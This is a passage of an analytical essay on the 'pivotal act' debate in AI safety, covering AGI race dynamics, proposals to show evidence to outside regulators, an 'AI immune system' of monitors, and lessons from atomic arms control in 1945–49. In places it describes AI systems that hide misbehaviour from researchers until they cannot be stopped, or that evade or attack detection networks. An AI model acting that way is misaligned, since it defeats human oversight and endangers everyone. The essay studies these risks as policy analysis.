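The founders soon had the same fear about each other. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of Musk's co-founders, told him in an email that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (*openai email archives*). They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis might create one, so they opposed any structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that they had started the company partly because nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are" (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies*, 2026).

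By July 2026, Musk was saying that OpenAI's founding, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

Musk and Altman were opponents in court, and each had reason to make his motives sound public-spirited. The emails are better evidence because they were written at the time. They fit Critch's account well, since worry that a rival would win helped produce a new competitor. But Musk was reacting to a philosophy he attributed to DeepMind, which is much vaguer than a plan to destroy other people's hardware. An explicit plan would presumably have alarmed him more, especially one like Yudkowsky's most plausible version, in which Hassabis sets up a sealed-off team.

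### Whether developers would race anyway

The same history supports a commenter's reply to Critch's post. If developers already race for money, for power and out of distrust of each other, one more reason to race may change little. The commenter added that most supporters of pivotal acts would see far less need for one if somebody could stop the existing race.

In the table above, with a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.8 to 1 adds only five percentage points to the chance of disaster, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds fifty. The reply therefore works only for developers that already hate each other, because the plan does little extra harm among them. It does a great deal of harm among developers on good terms, who include those most likely to cooperate on safety.

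Some people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a rival's intentions wouldn't affect anyone's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disagrees, arguing that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. If so, a developer can also make the race a little less intense by visibly not trying to win everything.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that Critch had listed the costs of planning a pivotal act without comparing them with the costs of the alternative. Critch answered that anyone planning such an act must get through the fear and distrust the project creates before they can carry it out. Wentworth understood this argument but still objected, because he thought that aiming for one actor instead of many raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing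 for how others would react.

Wentworth is right that a list of drawbacks doesn't settle the matter, but his own estimate is a very strong claim. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so even if the single actor were certain to succeed, the shared route could have at most a 1% chance. He gave no calculation to support this.

### The cost of refusing to think about it

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful. He thinks most of humanity's hope lies in somebody carrying one out. But he argues that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that an act will be needed should want people to prepare for it. If people are too embarrassed to discuss pivotal acts, a developer that does need to carry one out may rush into a bad plan at the last minute.

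If a pivotal act is needed only 10% of the time, whether planning one is worthwhile depends on how much harm the planning does in the other 90% of cases. Suppose that open planning raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points when an act is needed. Averaged over all cases, that is a gain of one point. If the planning also makes rivals more reckless and lowers the chance of survival by two points when no act is needed, the average loss is 1.8 points, and the planning does more harm than good. If it lowers that chance by only half a point, the average loss is 0.45 points, and the planning is worthwhile. Nobody has good estimates of either the benefit or the harm. Bensinger, who expects an act to be needed far more often than 10% of the time, could accept much larger side effects.

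One researcher who shared some of Critch's doubts told Bensinger that, on the forums where they were arguing, the stigma was mostly against modest proposals, which people tended to dismiss as unworkable. Bensinger replied that he would encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously, while saying that he gave them only a 2–5% chance of being what saves the world. In return, he hoped Critch and others would do the same for pivotal acts.

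Bensinger's point is a strong argument against a taboo on discussing pivotal acts, but it does little to defend Idea B, because academics can study pivotal acts in public without any developer adopting one as its business plan. Critch did want to discourage some talk, particularly jokes that a lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it has AGI. He had met at least a dozen people who said such things and meant them, and an outsider can't easily tell them from people who are joking.

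### Keeping the option without founding a project on it

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a compromise. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act might be a bad idea, but he thought that a well-meaning developer that finds it could stop all other AI projects should probably do so. That discovery would be evidence that rivals are close behind and that regulation has failed, because regulation didn't stop the developer from getting there.

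Alexander didn't think a norm like this would speed up the race. He argued that bad actors would seize power whatever the norm was, and that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. In the race model, the second claim means that $e$ is close to zero among the good teams.

OpenAI's early history is a problem for this argument. Its founders all said they wanted safe AGI for everyone's benefit, but they would not trust Hassabis or Musk with it. If every safety-minded laboratory publicly accepted Alexander's norm, each would know that the others might shut it down, which could produce much of the fear Critch described. The norm would still avoid some of the other problems Critch raised, since the developer would not have to recruit people for an attack or spend years preparing one.

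It would not remove the pressure to act rashly. Alexander said a team would have to weigh the risk that its own AI was unaligned against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to err in a particular direction. One reason to expect this is that a team that has spent years building an AI will want to believe it is safe, and will be deciding in a hurry.

Another commenter proposed a contract that might reduce both problems. Developers would agree in advance to stop their own projects if the creator of the first AGI asked them to, and the creator would agree to use the AGI in ways that also benefited them. Force would then be necessary only against those who refused to sign. In the race model, the promise to share the benefits would lower $e$, but only if the losers believed the winner would keep it.

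## The proposal to show evidence to neutral outsiders

A contract between developers would bind only those who signed it, and they would have to enforce it themselves. Critch's own alternative brings in people from outside the industry, preferably before anyone has an AGI. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes this proposal in only a few sentences, and much of the later argument has been about whether it could happen.

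### The missing premise

Both sides accept that unaligned AGI could kill everyone and that one careful developer is not enough. Critch attacks the argument that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore use it to create weapons against other projects' hardware, such as drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse charges. Critch says this doesn't follow, because a company with an AGI doesn't have to shut down the other projects itself.

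A simpler argument has the same gap. If the wiring in a house is bad enough to burn down the street, somebody should cut the power, but it doesn't follow that the neighbour who noticed should break in and do it, since he could show the wiring to an inspector. His case for breaking in is much stronger if no inspector would come in time.

So the argument also needs the premise that nobody else will act in time. Critch calls it a fallacy to assume that technologists must do everything themselves. A commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts are just much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, which isn't a fallacy. This seems right. Critch has found a premise that the short version of the argument omits, but Yudkowsky holds it and had already defended it at length against Ngo.

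Critch doubts the premise because he expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI. It could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, or hadn't thought them worrying. The outsiders could then help bring in regulation, so the company would not need to do everything by force at the last minute. Companies would still give advice and build some of the infrastructure, but they wouldn't make all the judgement calls.

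A demonstration can also be a threat. Critch's list of forcible methods includes showing competitors a powerful cyber or physical weapon and telling them to shut down "or else". The AI system might give a senator the same demonstration, but the senator is free to conclude that no action is needed. Critch originally wrote of supporting "legitimate" regulation. When a commenter complained that institutions use this word to dismiss whatever they dislike, he changed the phrase to regulation supported by a broader base of "consensual actors".

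For the proposal to prevent a catastrophe, five things have to go right:

1. Alarming evidence appears while there is still time to act on it.
2. The outsiders who see it believe it.
3. Those who believe it have the power to make rules, or can move people who do.
4. The rule covers everyone who could build a dangerous system.
5. The rule holds until somebody knows how to build AGI safely.

Critch describes the proposal in a few sentences, mostly about the evidence and the people who see it. He doesn't explain there how a rule would reach every AI builder or how long it would last.

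### Whether the evidence would come early enough

One commenter didn't expect any future turning point. They thought the existence of human intelligence, evolution and computers had for decades been enough reason to act, so they doubted that the next piece of evidence would change people's minds.

Another commenter described a more encouraging reaction among software engineers. When they heard about PaLM, a Google language model, or DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, they instinctively saw the systems as dangerous and started thinking about safety. They had no plan, but they now thought having one was important. This is an anecdote, and legislators may react differently, but it suggests that a working system can persuade people who had ignored the abstract argument.

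How powerful would the system have to be? A third commenter thought that governments would listen only to a demonstration that at least threatened to transform the world, since self-driving cars and protein folding clearly hadn't been enough. Let $V$ be the level of power at which a demonstration convinces governments, and let $D$, as before, be the level at which an unaligned system could kill everyone. Critch needs

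$$V < D.$$

This condition resembles the one for a weak pivotal act, but it is easier to meet because the demonstrated system doesn't have to stop anybody. An AI that breaks into a test copy of a bank's network could frighten a finance minister even if it were far from able to disable every AI project on Earth.

The gap between $V$ and $D$ also has to be long enough for governments to act. If AI systems take one year to get from $V$ to $D$, and governments need three years to agree on a rule and enforce it, the rule will come two years too late, even if the demonstration is perfectly convincing.

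Preparation could shorten the delay. The commenter who mentioned the software engineers argued that a shock doesn't make politicians smarter but may change their priorities. Someone who had already met everyone at the FDA, the US drug regulator, and had factories and trial designs ready when COVID-19 arrived would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. Similarly, people could draft AI rules and develop ways to check compliance before most politicians care.

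Timing also matters because outside regulation has its best chance while no developer has an AGI to consult. One critic of Critch argued that a developer's attitude to pivotal acts would hardly matter once it had an aligned AGI, because the AGI would tell it whether acting alone was best. Someone replied that a pivotal process might end with nobody building an autonomous AGI until alignment was solved. The critic accepted this, but said the case for a process then depended on completing it before an AGI-assisted act became possible, and he thought a huge project to solve the technical problem had much better odds.

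### Who would be watching

A commenter asked Critch which neutral but influential observers he had in mind. The commenter said that politicians play signalling games and can't engage with reality, and doubted that a group of powerful people would start acting competently and benevolently once they had clear evidence. The commenter added that many of the clever people who knew about AI already understood the danger, and that convincing the rest might bring a bit more research funding.

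Someone else suspected that this pessimism came partly from the libertarian background of some of the field's founders, and that governments might be less slow and incompetent than those founders assumed. Critch later complained that on the forum where much of this debate took place, it felt awkward even to suggest that outsiders might recognise the danger and be worth working with.

Neither reply shows that a suitable audience exists. But the objection's standard is too high, because a legislator doesn't have to be wise or benevolent to vote for restrictions on something that frightens her constituents.

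Neutral outsiders may be harder to find than competent ones. Critch's outsiders need influence but must have no stake in the developer's success, and people who meet one requirement often don't meet the other. An independent scientist may have no stake, but she can't pass a law. A defence minister has influence, but after seeing an AI system break into well-protected computers, he may want one for his own army, and he would then no longer be neutral.

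One commenter expected states to react more strongly to AI than to other dangers, because a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would reveal a threat to the state itself. Officials would then have a selfish reason to regulate AI, but also to make sure their own country had the strongest system. The commenter doesn't explain why the push to regulate would be stronger.

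### What a demonstration gives away

The same problem affects everyone else who hears about the demonstration. One commenter expected AI's impressive capabilities to create orders of magnitude more economic pressure to build it than political pressure to regulate it. Another pointed out that if a group suddenly began curing diseases, rivals who knew which research paths it had been following would have a hint about how to build an AGI. Even rivals who didn't know which group had succeeded would have only five or ten serious candidates to look at.

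Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shares this worry. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), he warns that news of what the best systems can do may make careless developers race harder or show them which abilities to aim for. He would therefore share techniques for making AI safer with everyone, show demonstrations of power and danger only to selected people, and give no outsiders the files needed to run the system.

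The effect of a demonstration also depends on what the developer shows. Karnofsky has described a case in which an AI system misbehaves and further training appears to fix the problem completely, but researchers then examine the system's internal workings and find that it is checking every situation for a chance to misbehave secretly or decisively. A minister who saw this would learn that the system is dangerous without learning much about what it could do for him. Critch wrote about showing surprising capabilities, which would make the system much more attractive to the minister.

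However, evidence of hidden misbehaviour is hard to get. Karnofsky himself warns that training may teach a system to hide its dangerous tendencies until people can no longer stop it. A developer might then be able to show impressive capabilities but no clear proof of danger. Even if shown proof, a rival could blame the developer's training methods and decide that its own would work better.

### The AI immune system

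*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives Critch's fullest account of what outside help might achieve. Its example is the AI immune system of secure networks and electromagnetic pulse devices. Critch asked readers to assume that the finished network would be enough, because he wanted to discuss how it might come about.

Critch admitted that spreading a task over many actors usually makes it harder. But he thought that in this case it would be both easier and safer, partly because nobody would have to fill a laboratory with people who think like "villains", a phrase he took from Wentworth.

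Yudkowsky replied that a worldwide network would need coercion no matter who built it. He asked whether the plan included, besides monitoring, using AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed it. He also asked who would control the drones and whether the world dictatorship running the network would stay friendly to its citizens. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are frightening.

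A commenter who worked on hardware and software systems said that, as far as they knew, pulse devices of this kind still use explosives, which would make the network more like a set of missiles. A network in the United States might then have to fire into China or Russia if the rogue AI seemed to be there. Critch's version partly avoids this problem, because each state could install devices on its own territory. But if a state refuses, the others must either accept that its territory isn't covered or use force. Yudkowsky's point therefore holds for any version that has to cover the whole world.

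The engineer was fairly confident that the network could resist hackers. Many separate machines would inspect internet traffic, and each could send only a simple encrypted alert, in a fixed format, to a central computer with no other connection to the outside. People would review each alert before the network acted. Nobody could say what evidence of a rogue AI would look like, which was a harder problem.

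Another commenter explained why this leaves the designers without a good option. Imprecise detectors would shut down harmless computers everywhere if they react quickly, and a rogue AI could probably go unnoticed if they react slowly. Precise detectors that never receive updates would require the designers to have solved a very difficult problem once and for all. If the detectors are updated regularly, the rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates.

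Even rare mistakes would matter at this scale. Suppose the network monitors a billion computers and raises one false alarm a year for every million of them. Reviewers would have to catch 1,000 false alarms each year to keep the network from destroying innocent people's equipment.

These problems count against the example more than against pivotal processes in general. A rule that applied only to very large data centres would require monitoring far fewer places. But Critch didn't develop such a rule, and several readers wanted him to. One said the general advantages of shared action are irrelevant if nobody can describe a good example of it. Another asked Critch to name just three of the "many viable options" for regulation he had mentioned.

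The demand is slightly unfair, because Yudkowsky doesn't recommend his own concrete example. Still, it is easy to see why nobody could build a dangerous AGI without the hardware. Critch's readers had no equally clear picture of where his process would end.

### Whether many steps would be too slow

Bensinger had a different objection to Critch's claim that a process is safer. He distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from a plan that is unlikely to be followed by one. For example, the FDA blocked testing in the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm.

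Bensinger applied this to a careful developer that already has an AGI and has to consult many other institutions before using it. He favoured slowing the whole field down before that point, but expected that by then the careful projects would already be slower than the careless ones. Each extra step might give somebody else time to destroy the world first, or push the careful project to cut corners on alignment to save time. He also feared that long plans with many actors would make mistakes harder to spot.

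The objection is strong against a process that holds back only the most careful developer but much weaker against a rule that slows all developers equally, so it again matters most which developers the rule covers.

A researcher replied that the idea of a pivotal act leads people to overlook small changes that add up. For example, a programme might have an 80% chance each year of getting a fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously. No single year would be pivotal, but several successful years could change how the whole industry behaves. Bensinger answered that he wasn't dismissing such plans, and that complexity was just one drawback to weigh. They also disagreed about how suddenly AGI would arrive, which matters because gradual change looks much better to someone who expects dangerous capabilities to develop gradually.

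### Comparing the odds

Wentworth thought a single actor was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together. He noted that governments had not even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. He later wrote that he should lose some credit for this pessimism because governments had since moved slightly closer to stopping AI work, but he still didn't expect a ban.

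The rough calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate what his claim would require. Each number is the chance that a step succeeds if the steps above it have succeeded. The coordination column treats belief and power as a single step.

| Acting alone | Chance | Coordinating | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful developer gets AGI first, with enough of a lead | 0.2 | Alarming evidence appears in time | 0.7 |
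| Its AGI is aligned | 0.3 | People with power believe it | 0.5 |
| Nobody stops the project before it acts | 0.5 | The rule covers every builder | 0.1 |
| The act stops all rivals and keeps them stopped | 0.3 | The rule holds long enough | 0.4 |
| **All four steps** | **0.009** | **All four steps** | **0.014** |

Both plans would almost certainly fail on these numbers, with coordination slightly ahead at 1.4% against 0.9%. The order reverses if the chance that the rule covers every builder falls below

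$$\frac{0.009}{0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.064.$$

Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to tell 0.1 from 0.064, so the calculation can't show which plan is better. It is more useful for testing Wentworth's claim. With the other numbers unchanged, acting alone would be a hundred times more likely to succeed only if the chance of full coverage were about one in 1,550. Someone might believe the chance is that low, but the failure to ban one kind of virus research is weak evidence for it.

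Yudkowsky would reject the table for another reason. He thinks 0.3 is much too high for alignment. If the true figure is 0.03, acting alone succeeds only 0.09% of the time. A lower figure does less immediate damage to coordination, because governments don't need an aligned AGI to stop other projects, but the rule would have to last longer while researchers worked on the harder problem. Pessimism about alignment is a strong reason both to want other projects stopped and to doubt that an AGI is the right tool for stopping them.

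The table also treats the plans as alternatives, but they can be combined. One commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, a framing Critch liked. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no superintelligence. Neither case is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of both abilities, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other.

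### Plans that use both

The simplest combination is to try governments first and act alone if they fail. If neither attempt affected the other, the chance of success on the numbers above would be

$$0.014 + (1 - 0.014) \times 0.009 \approx 0.023,$$

which is better than either plan alone. But governments and rivals might find out about the fallback and become less willing to cooperate. If that pushed the chance of full coverage from 0.1 to below about 0.036, the developer would do better to have no fallback at all.

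A commenter raised a related problem with a proposal to combine the two. The group would have to decide when to give up on governments, and if it gave up easily, its plan would turn into Idea B, in which the developers themselves prepare to destroy hardware. Asking an AGI for help with persuasion could also go wrong. It might begin with ordinary lobbying and end with the AGI running the government behind the scenes, which would be little better than a pivotal act.

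Karnofsky's plan has no such switch from asking to attacking. He divides the companies and governments that matter into cautious and incautious ones. Together, the cautious ones should always be strong enough to contain the others, either by stopping them from releasing misaligned AI or by keeping that AI from causing a catastrophe. He thinks this could go well without any single event people would recognise as a pivotal act.

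The monitoring part of the plan starts with voluntary rules. Researchers develop tests for dangerous AI systems, and leading companies promise not to build or release a system that the tests show to be dangerous. Investors and potential employees press new companies to make the same promise. Governments later write the rules into law and enforceable treaties, and watch for projects that break them.

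The plan allows for force. Karnofsky notes that the United States already looks for signs of secret nuclear weapons programmes in other countries without asking permission. He thinks that in an emergency, governments might use sanctions, cyberattacks or even military strikes against a dangerous AI project. This is close to what Critch wanted from Idea A, because states would hold the weapons.

Karnofsky expects even a weak standard with loopholes to be useful if it makes a few leading companies more careful, whereas the table counts a rule that misses one builder as a failure. Safe AI systems would then help to contain the projects that escaped the rules. They could find and repair security holes before a misaligned system used them, and the misaligned system would have more trouble making money or finding allies among safe systems of similar power. This depends on defence keeping up with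 attack, which Yudkowsky doubts.

Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) describes the leading developer's job most clearly. It imagines a company called Magma that is close to building extremely powerful AI. Magma first tries to align its own systems. It then tries to prevent others from releasing misaligned ones, probably with some help from its own AI. Karnofsky also imagines an outside body called IAIA, which he treats in less detail because nothing like it exists. He leaves open how Magma and IAIA should divide their efforts, since this would depend heavily on the situation.

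A lead of several months would be valuable to a company like Magma even if it never attacked anyone. Magma could have its AI systems do a lot of alignment research. If that failed, it could use them to produce very strong demonstrations of the danger, which would give Critch's outsiders better evidence. The systems might also help rival projects trust each other, since each project could let the other's AI inspect its work on the condition that the AI reported only signs of danger.

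*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* reports two readers' estimates of the chance that Magma, in Karnofsky's scenario, would avoid an AI-caused existential catastrophe. One reader estimated 25%, with a range of 10–50%, and the other 56%, with a range of 42–78%. These figures are much higher than those in the table above, but they are for an easier outcome, since they include worlds that survive because alignment turned out to be simple. The first reader thought that doubling the effort spent on reducing the risk would change it by only about 3% in relative terms, and the second thought it would change by only about 0.4%.

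The plan relies on Magma being as cautious as it believes it is. A commenter feared that every AI company would see itself as the careful one and use this to justify more capabilities research, without knowing when to stop. Karnofsky agreed that a developer can easily convince itself that its systems are safer than others'. He disclosed a personal interest in the question, since his wife was president of Anthropic and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later joined Anthropic.

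He has since told the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2025) that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, though he still gave roughly even odds of a good outcome. In the same interview, he rejected the common view that AI developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, many developers don't want to stop, so a promise that rivals will stop too won't be enough. Somebody would also have to convince them of the danger, or a government would have to force them to stop.

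## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some people wanted it to give up this monopoly in exchange for international control of the technology. Others wanted it to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before Soviet scientists could build a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies these years for lessons about AI and treats them as a rare case in which influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

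### The proposal to demonstrate the bomb

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory sent the American government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) proposed that the United States reveal the bomb by exploding it in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then tell the world that it had such a weapon, had not used it in war, and would renounce it if other countries helped supervise a ban. It might still use the bomb against Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

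The Franck Report was mainly concerned with trust. It argued that if the United States secretly built the bomb and then suddenly destroyed a city with it, other countries would find it hard to believe that the United States wanted to abolish such weapons. The report also argued that the Soviet Union would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad, so only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement.

But they did not always favour a demonstration. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the demonstration. If the government thought an agreement unlikely, they wanted it to keep the bomb secret for as long as possible, because other countries would be more reluctant to enter the race while unsure whether the bomb worked. Critch's commenters raised the same problem about demonstrations of AI.

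James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town.

Four days later, the government's scientific panel gave its own advice in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). The panel's members were Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. They wrote that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They felt an obligation to help save American lives. They also leaned towards the view of colleagues who cared more about preventing war in general than about eliminating this one weapon, and who thought that military use would improve international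 prospects.

The panel judged a demonstration mainly by whether it would make Japan surrender, while Franck's group cared most about what would happen after the war. The panel addressed part of Franck's concern by recommending that the government tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and invite their suggestions. On 21 June, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, sided with the panel against a demonstration. It went less far than the panel on informing the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the committee concluded that President Truman should mention at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing a new kind of weapon. Truman avoided giving Stalin a clear account even at Potsdam.

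The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own bomb project. An explosion on an empty island might have damaged trust less, but it would still have proved that the bomb worked.

### International ownership of the dangerous materials

By early 1946, the danger was obvious to almost everyone, and the new United Nations had set up an Atomic Energy Commission to discuss it. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, to prepare an American position. Oppenheimer wrote much of the plan.

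*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) rejected a simple treaty banning the bomb, arguing that an agency built around such a promise offered little hope of security. Inspection alone would not be enough either, because a uranium mine or a reactor can serve a power station or a bomb factory, and an inspector would have to work out which its owner intended. The report therefore called for an international Atomic Development Authority to own every uranium mine and run every activity with a military use. Any national mine would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

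The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a great advantage. States could still run power stations, under licence and inspection, on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing was the plan's weakest technical point. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that it would not work reliably.

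The plan required the United States to hand over its bombs only at the end of a series of stages, and didn't specify when the country would stop making new ones.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had made several changes to the plan. Acheson and Lilienthal had relied on openness and cooperation, but Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to prevent any country from blocking punishment with its Security Council veto. His version returned mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted to survey Soviet uranium and other resources first, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

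Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, and Baruch was asking to see both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Wallace also thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided.

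Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed the order and put disarmament first. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before it had any assurance that the Soviet project had stopped.

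When the commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention was in effect a veto.

### The tests at Bikini

In July 1946, during the talks, the American military tested two atomic bombs on a fleet of surplus and captured warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones. The tests resembled the demonstration that Franck had wanted, but their purpose was to see what the bomb did to ships. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests to rivalry between the armed services.

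The first bomb, on 1 July, sank only five of about ninety ships, and many observers reported that it was less impressive than they had expected. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who was there, wrote that the public's awe of the bomb had largely given way to unjustified relief. The second bomb, on 25 July, exploded underwater and drenched much of the fleet in radioactive water that crews could not scrub off. The contamination was arguably the more frightening result, but it was harder to see. The Soviet press treated the tests as evidence that the Americans weren't serious about disarmament.

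The observers at Bikini had read about a weapon that destroyed cities, and they were reassured when they saw most of the ships still afloat. A developer's demonstration of an AI system could reassure legislators in the same way if the system performs poorly that day.

### Why the talks failed

In 1946, the evidence about the atomic bomb was alarming, and policymakers believed it. Talks on international control still broke down because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a rule that covered everyone who could build the bomb.

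Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the proposals for international control of the bomb. Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans that there was no secret Soviet bomb project would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors and, after August 1945, was fully committed to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building one.

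American support for international control was also weaker than it looked. Many officials thought the United States needed the bomb to defend Europe, because the Soviet army was much larger than the American one. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one with major concessions, since they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Spy scandals in February 1946 and disputes over Iran and Turkey made compromise harder, and by the middle of the year the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

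Some support for international control came from officials who had little to lose politically. Stimson argued for it to the cabinet in September 1945, just before he retired. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up the Acheson–Lilienthal committee when his influence was fading. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of ambitious agreements should look for officials near the end of their careers. Such officials are closer than most to Critch's neutral outsiders, because they have influence but less of a personal stake. But they also soon leave office, and Baruch, who did not share their commitment, took over the plan soon after the committee finished it.

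### What is different about AI

AI looks harder to control than the bomb in several ways. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, and it had little proven economic value, whereas private companies build AI and people already use it throughout the economy. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, and governments can restrict uranium without disrupting much other industry, but the same AI chips can train a harmless system or a dangerous one. The Acheson–Lilienthal planners gambled on denaturing because they needed a clear line between peaceful and military uses, and nobody has found one as clear for AI.

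The danger from AI is also harder to see. Photographs of Hiroshima showed anyone what an atomic bomb could do, but the case that an AI system might escape its developers' control depends much more on theory. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a new technology may cause no such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it.

Other differences are more encouraging. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1946 and that their interests were less completely opposed. AI research is also more open than atomic research was, which makes it harder for one official to control what everyone else knows. But openness also helps new builders, so there are more of them to cover.

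Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan and superintelligence, suggests that a powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Nuclear technology ended up under the partial kind, after the United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952 and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Partial measures would be less reassuring for AI if Yudkowsky is right that missing one project is enough to kill everyone, which is also a problem for the people now drafting treaties on superintelligence.

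### Threatening war while the monopoly lasted

If the Soviet Union would not agree to international control, the United States could try to impose it. In 1949 the analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear facilities. Several American generals also favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, was the most surprising supporter, because he had opposed the First World War. He wanted a world government with a monopoly on major weapons. In a letter of 1 September 1945, he wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, to establish a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. In an article the next month, he proposed a confederation, led by the United States, that the Soviet Union would have to join.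 If the Soviet Union still refused after time to consider, he wrote, war would be justifiable and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find".

On 3 December 1947, Bertrand Russell told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He added, "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce." By May 1948 he had lost this confidence and wrote in a private letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

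Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions that critics often treat as one. The first is that the West should simply attack. The second is that it should threaten to attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international controls, and that the threat will probably work. The third is that it should make the threat even though it will probably fail. Perkins finds that Russell never took the first position, publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947, and took the third only in the letter of May 1948. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, prefers to say that Russell advocated a conditional threat, not preventive war. Perkins replied that the label mattered little so long as people understood the policy.

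Russell's later account was less careful. According to The Spectator (1996), a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia, and he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

A small calculation shows how he could keep the policy while losing faith in the threat. Let a peace under international control be worth 1, an immediate war $w$, and doing nothing $r$. If Stalin would yield with probability $q$, and the West would carry out its threat, then threatening is better than doing nothing when

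$$q + (1 - q)w > r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{r - w}{1 - w}.$$

With $w = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, the threat is worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of working. But if doing nothing is no better than an immediate war, any chance is enough. By November 1948, Russell was close to thinking that doing nothing was no better. He told an audience at Westminster School that month that a war before Russia had atomic bombs would be better than one afterwards. He denied newspaper reports that he had urged immediate war.

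His argument depended on a very low value for $r$, because he expected an arms race to end in a far worse war. The superpowers did enter an arms race, but they did not fight an atomic war. That one outcome doesn't prove the risk was small, but it is evidence against treating a later war as nearly certain. The case for a pivotal act likewise depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is if nobody acts.

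The American government did not adopt these proposals, for practical and moral reasons. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Others expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union without a war. A limited strike would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that millions of Soviet citizens would have died, as would hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.

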